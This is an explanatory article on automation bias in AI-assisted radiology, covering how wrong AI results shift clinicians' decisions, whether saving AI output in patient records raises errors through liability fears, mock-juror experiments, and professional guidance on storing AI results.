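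The researchers knew the diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong prediction. They also hid some correct ones, which made up about 11% of the hidden predictions. A real program would have to use its own uncertainty to select which predictions to hide, and would show some wrong ones. The results below cover only decisions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or was one of those correct ones.

| Condition | Correct treatment decisions | False negatives (needed treatment not given) | False positives (unneeded treatment given) |
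|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions eliminated almost all of the increase in overtreatment but none of the increase in undertreatment. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that the message gave no indication either way about the disease, yet they acted as if it made the disease less likely. The readers in the CAD study had responded similarly to images without marks, though they had better reason to. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the predictions still shown may also have drawn attention away from the hidden ones. We therefore can't assume that hiding an AI's predictions on difficult cases will lead clinicians to decide as they would without AI.

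### Experience and the type of error

The experiments with a baseline consistently show that a program's failure to flag disease can make clinicians miss it. Their results are less consistent on false alarms and on whether experience protects readers from being misled.

Kim's results suggest that it does, and so do Dratsch's, with the reservation about hard images. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) suggests the same. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in images, first on their own and then with AI, and those with more professional experience relied on the AI less. Experts changed a correct judgment after wrong advice at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

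The AI's misses badly affected the British screening readers in the eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues, despite the readers' median of 14 years' experience. On the 14 cancers that the program failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On the 14 healthy women with false alarms, however, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The session without AI came first, so practice may explain some of this rise, but it cannot explain the fall in sensitivity.

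Experience may help against false alarms much more than against misses, which would reconcile these findings. An experienced radiologist can examine a mark and recognize a harmless loop in a blood vessel, but has no reason to look again when the mark is missing. According to *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna, drew a similar contrast in an editorial on the study. She added that experienced radiologists who are used to a good program may not notice when a software update changes its performance.

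The Brown study only partly fits this, because false alarms there raised the rate of unneeded CTs among radiologists with up to 14 years of experience. The form of the AI result may matter, since the Brown radiologists saw the word "Abnormal," sometimes with a box, while Taib's readers saw a suspicion score for each marked area. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman's mammogram on which the program's three marks scored only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI and two did with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them. Taib's readers also had less room to get worse, since they had wrongly recalled most of these women when reading alone.

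None of these experiments compared novices with experts on cancers that the AI missed while also measuring how both groups did alone. The closest evidence concerns skill rather than years of practice. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues studied CAD in mammography in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*. Roy and colleagues report that, in that study, CAD raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy cases, and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best. Good readers find more of the difficult cancers by themselves, so a program that leaves those cancers unmarked can cause them to miss more.

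## Saved AI results and the fear of liability

When the AI was wrong, the radiologists at Brown made slightly more errors if they believed its result would stay in the patient's file (Keep) than if they believed it would be deleted (Delete). On the eight healthy chests with a false alarm, they recommended an unneeded CT in 86.0% of readings in Keep and 80.5% in Delete (p = 0.03). On the four cancers with a wrong "Normal," they missed the cancer in 33.0% of readings in Keep and 26.7% in Delete (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues present deletion as one of two ways to reduce the harm from wrong AI results, and they suggest it works by removing a legal risk.

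### The size of the difference

Five radiologists each read eight false alarms, so a gap of 5.5 percentage points comes to about two readings out of 40. The gap for missed cancers comes to about one reading out of 20.

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper and ignores its statistical model, shows that a difference of two readings is weak evidence. Each radiologist saw each false alarm in both sessions, which gives 40 pairs of answers. Only the pairs in which the answer changed can favor one session over the other. If saving the result made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way. If all *n* changes go the same way, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. Five changes give 0.063 and six give 0.031, so a p-value below 0.05 would require at least six changes in the same direction. A net difference of two readings gives a p-value of at least 0.5.

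The paper's model uses the data differently and can produce a smaller p-value, but it relies on the same few readings. Its p-value of 0.03 would still be above the 0.025 threshold for a strict correction for two comparisons, one for each type of error.

The paper's key points mention a benefit of deletion only for false positives, but the data don't show that saving a result affects only false positives. The gap for missed cancers was larger in percentage points, though it was based on half as many readings.

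Radiologists showed almost no sign of agreeing more with a saved result when it was right. On the 78 images with correct results, the error rates in Keep and Delete differed by one percentage point or less, and on the correctly cleared chests, radiologists agreed with the saved result slightly less often. A general tendency to agree more with saved results should have raised agreement on these images too, but agreement was already around 90% or higher, which left little room for an increase.

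### The liability explanation and its rivals

During discovery in an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including an AI result in the patient's file. If the AI labels a radiograph "Abnormal," the radiologist disagrees and recommends no CT, and the patient turns out to have cancer, the patient's lawyer can show a jury that the program found what the radiologist missed. That is much harder to prove without a saved result. A radiologist who is unsure about a shadow therefore has a reason to order the CT when the "Abnormal" is on file. This is Bernstein and colleagues' assumption about what radiologists consider safe, which they did not test.

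Fear of liability explains errors after a wrong "Abnormal" much better than errors after a wrong "Normal." A radiologist who orders a CT against a saved "Normal" risks only an unneeded scan, which is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. Fear of liability should therefore increase false positives and leave missed cancers unchanged, or even reduce them. Yet the radiologists also missed more cancers in Keep. Perhaps they felt that a saved "Normal" would excuse a miss, because the program had missed the cancer too. Otherwise, the increase in missed cancers comes from chance or something unrelated to liability.

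Perhaps a saved result seems more credible. A company that puts its output in the patient's file appears to trust it, while the script for Delete described the AI feedback as only an aid.

Embarrassment is another possible explanation. The radiologists thought that Atalay, a senior colleague, would judge their performance, and they could expect him to see where they had overruled a correct AI result in the Keep sessions but not in the others. A radiologist could want to avoid looking worse than a computer without thinking about lawsuits.

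Bernstein may also have influenced the answers. He read each AI result aloud, knowing whether the session was Keep or Delete and expecting more errors in one of them. He didn't know which patients had cancer, so he could not have steered anyone toward a particular mistake, but he may have sounded more definite in Keep without noticing, which a recorded voice would have prevented.

None of the readers faced any real legal risk, which Bernstein and colleagues call the most important limitation. They think the artificial setting probably weakened the effect, which is plausible if radiologists carry habits from the clinic into an experiment. But the lack of legal risk also makes it harder to attribute the difference to fear of a lawsuit. An experiment could separate the explanations by adding a condition in which the result stays in the file but the law bars lawyers from using it. The extra errors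 should disappear in that condition if liability is the cause, and remain if credibility is.

### Mock jurors and the radiologist who overruled the AI

Members of the Brown group have also used mock jurors to test whether overruling an AI is legally dangerous. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the results of their first experiment, published in NEJM AI in 2025. In that experiment, 652 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and another 682 read about one who missed a lung cancer. Both cases involved a CT scan. Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) adds that the first patient suffered irreversible brain damage and the second died.

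The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the case. The participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows how many decided against the radiologist.

| Version | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI also missed it; jurors learn that 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
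| AI found it; jurors learn that 50% of its alarms are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors judged a radiologist who missed an abnormality more harshly when the AI had found it. For the brain bleed, the increase over the version without AI was 16.6 points (p = 0.01). When the AI had also missed the bleed, the result did not differ significantly from the version without AI (p = 0.33). So radiologists have some reason to fear overruling a saved "Abnormal," which fits the liability explanation for false positives. A saved "Normal" does not clearly protect a radiologist who misses a cancer, although radiologists may believe that it does.

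Telling jurors the program's error rates helped the radiologist in the brain bleed case. Jurors who knew that half of the program's alarms were wrong could see why a radiologist might dismiss one. If the program is wrong on only 1% of the scans it calls normal, a bleed it missed was probably hard to see. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic and become more sympathetic to radiologists when they learn it makes mistakes. The error rates made less difference in the lung cancer case, which is closer to the chest radiograph study. Even when jurors knew that half of the program's alarms were wrong, 73.1% decided against the radiologist who had overruled it.

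A second experiment, published in Nature Health in March 2026, used the brain bleed case again. The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* gives the details. The AI correctly flagged the scan, the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can make a bleed worse. Half of the 282 participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI result, and the others read that the radiologist had interpreted it first without AI and then again with the result. Of the jurors told about a single reading, 106 of 142 (74.7%) decided against the radiologist, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) of those told about two readings (p = 0.0002).

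The second figure is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, so reading twice may remove most of the penalty for overruling the program. The comparison is rough because the two experiments had different participants. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of a second look from the benefit of forming an opinion before seeing the AI result. According to AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), it is also unknown whether two readings would help when the AI misses the abnormality. Bernstein acknowledges there that reading everything twice takes longer and that each practice will have to weigh the extra time against the legal risk.

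These experiments measure the opinions of lay people who read a short description. They do not measure verdicts, because a real jury hears expert witnesses and deliberates. Most malpractice cases settle out of court, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The experiments also do not measure what radiologists do. The readings for the chest radiograph study ended in January 2022, years before either result appeared, so the five radiologists could only have acted on a general belief about what juries think.

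The "no AI" condition is also a poor stand-in for a deleted result. If a radiologist used an AI program and the hospital erased its output, the patient's lawyer may still learn that the program ran and ask what it found. Neither experiment included such a case, and lawyers and radiologists have argued about such cases for two decades.

### Radiologists' own accounts

Some radiologists describe the motive that Bernstein and colleagues propose. For example, two readers in the aneurysm experiment by Kim and colleagues said that legal worries would lead them to follow up doubtful AI findings. Another reader said that such findings also unsettle referring doctors, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with them. Kim and colleagues consider the legal concern partly reasonable because the official instructions for AI programs in radiology commonly make the user legally responsible.

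The comments about legal risk came from two of the more experienced readers, who were describing what they might do in practice. In the experiment, where a wrong decision could not lead to a lawsuit, the experienced groups hardly changed their recommendations after a false alarm. This difference supports the argument that an experiment without legal risk may understate the effect of liability. But no one has checked the two readers' comments against their clinical work.

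### The dispute over CAD marks

Radiologists faced the same choice with the marks that older CAD software placed on mammograms. AuntMinnie (2005) reported that most customers of one CAD company discarded the marks after writing their reports, and an engineer at the company estimated that radiologists had thrown away more than 8 million sets.

Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who wrote often about malpractice, saw no duty to keep the CAD marks once the radiologist had signed a report stating that CAD was used, unless the law or professional standards changed. He warned that if CAD had marked the place where a cancer later developed, a jury would assume that the radiologist had made an error of judgment. Thomas Greeson, a healthcare lawyer, added that the software did not always mark the same film in the same way. A saved printout might come from the only run of several that marked a faint sign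 of cancer, and the radiologist could not prove that it was an exception.

Matthew Freedman, a radiologist who had testified as an expert in malpractice cases, recommended keeping the marks. A missing record can make it look as if the radiologist is hiding something, and a saved one might show that the software also missed the cancer. R. James Brenner, another radiologist, warned of spoliation, the legal term for destroying evidence. A patient's lawyer would tell the jury that the radiologist had thrown the evidence away, which usually counts against the defendant.

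Gray v. Fairview General Hospital, a 2004 Ohio case, shows that CAD can help the defense. An expert witness ran the software on the disputed mammogram for the trial, and it did not mark the cancer that the radiologists had allegedly overlooked. The jury found no proof of negligence, but it is unknown how much the CAD evidence mattered.

The dispute had changed little ten years later. Ridley (2015), in *Tackling medicolegal concerns in PACS*, the archive where hospitals store medical images, described Eliot Siegel and Jonathan Mezrich's online survey of 47 radiologists. In the survey, 23% generally archived CAD output, 72% rarely or never did, and 81% worried that archived results could lead to more lawsuits or greater liability. The survey was small and its respondents chose to take part, but it suggests that the fear was common well before the experiment at Brown.

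Siegel and Mezrich argued for keeping the marks, along with the software version that produced them, because information a radiologist used to reach a diagnosis belongs in the medical record. Berlin compared CAD to an informal conversation with a colleague, which no one records. Siegel replied that radiologists bill for CAD but not for such conversations.

Siegel's point applies more strongly to the AI result in the Brown study. A CAD mark only suggests where to look, whereas "Abnormal" answers the question that the radiologist has to decide. A hospital that deleted such answers because they might help patients in court would find the policy hard to defend. The measured benefit is also small, since at the error rates in the Brown study, deletion would prevent less than one unneeded CT for every 45 healthy patients.

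Radiology practices still differ on whether to save AI results. On *The Reading Room Podcast* (Hall, 2026), Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital said that her group does not save the output of its AI program for breast ultrasound. The program may recommend a biopsy for a mass that the radiologist knows has been stable for a year, and if every result were saved, the radiologists would have to explain each disagreement. Amy Patel's hospital in Missouri does save the output, partly to audit the software. Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh pointed out that AI programs change quickly, so running a newer version later cannot prove what the original result was.

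### Guidance on storing results and recording disagreement

The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, approved in 2026, advises against permanently storing AI output unless a radiologist has incorporated it into the normal reporting process. This would keep unreviewed results out of the record. The guidance is less clear about the hardest case, a result that the radiologist reviewed and rejected. The College asks practices to consider whether radiologists should report the AI output, which some states may require by law, and whether they should note that they agree or disagree with it. Each practice's own policy on retention and deletion applies to the results. The College stresses that the document does not set a legal standard of care.

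In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a 2026 consultation draft, comes closer to requiring storage. Under the draft, AI findings must go to both the image archive and the radiology information system, the database that manages examinations and reports. Radiologists remain legally responsible for the interpretation whether or not they use AI. The draft has no rule on recording disagreement in an individual report.

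It also calls for the AI analysis to be ready before the radiologist starts reading, but recommends hiding the AI's marks from trainees until they have formed their own opinion. The mock jurors favored that order for a qualified radiologist too.

Hospitals need some record of disagreements between AI and radiologists to find out whether a program works. The College's final guidance on monitoring, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting* (2026), tells departments to track how often AI and humans disagree and how this affects patients. A hospital that erased every result after the reading could not do this. It could keep the results in a quality-control database separate from the patient's file, but a lawyer might still be able to obtain them. The American College of Radiology (2026) runs a registry, Assess-AI, that compares AI results with radiologists' reports using data stripped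 of patients' identities. Hospitals can still look up the individual disagreements locally.

Carey (2026), in *ECR*, reports that some people at a European Congress of Radiology session on 5 March 2026 feared that a recorded disagreement with AI could count against them legally. Hugh Harvey, a British radiologist and consultant, answered that trends matter more than single cases. If a whole department keeps disagreeing with a program, the program probably has a problem, but if only one radiologist disagrees, the problem may be the radiologist. This is a sensible way to monitor software, but it doesn't address the fear of a lawsuit, which usually concerns one decision about one patient.

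New liability laws could make agreeing with the AI look even safer to radiologists. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws protecting doctors when an AI product injures a patient despite proper use. Such a law would mainly help a doctor who followed a wrong result. A radiologist who overruled a correct result would probably get no protection, because the radiologist's own mistake would have caused the injury.
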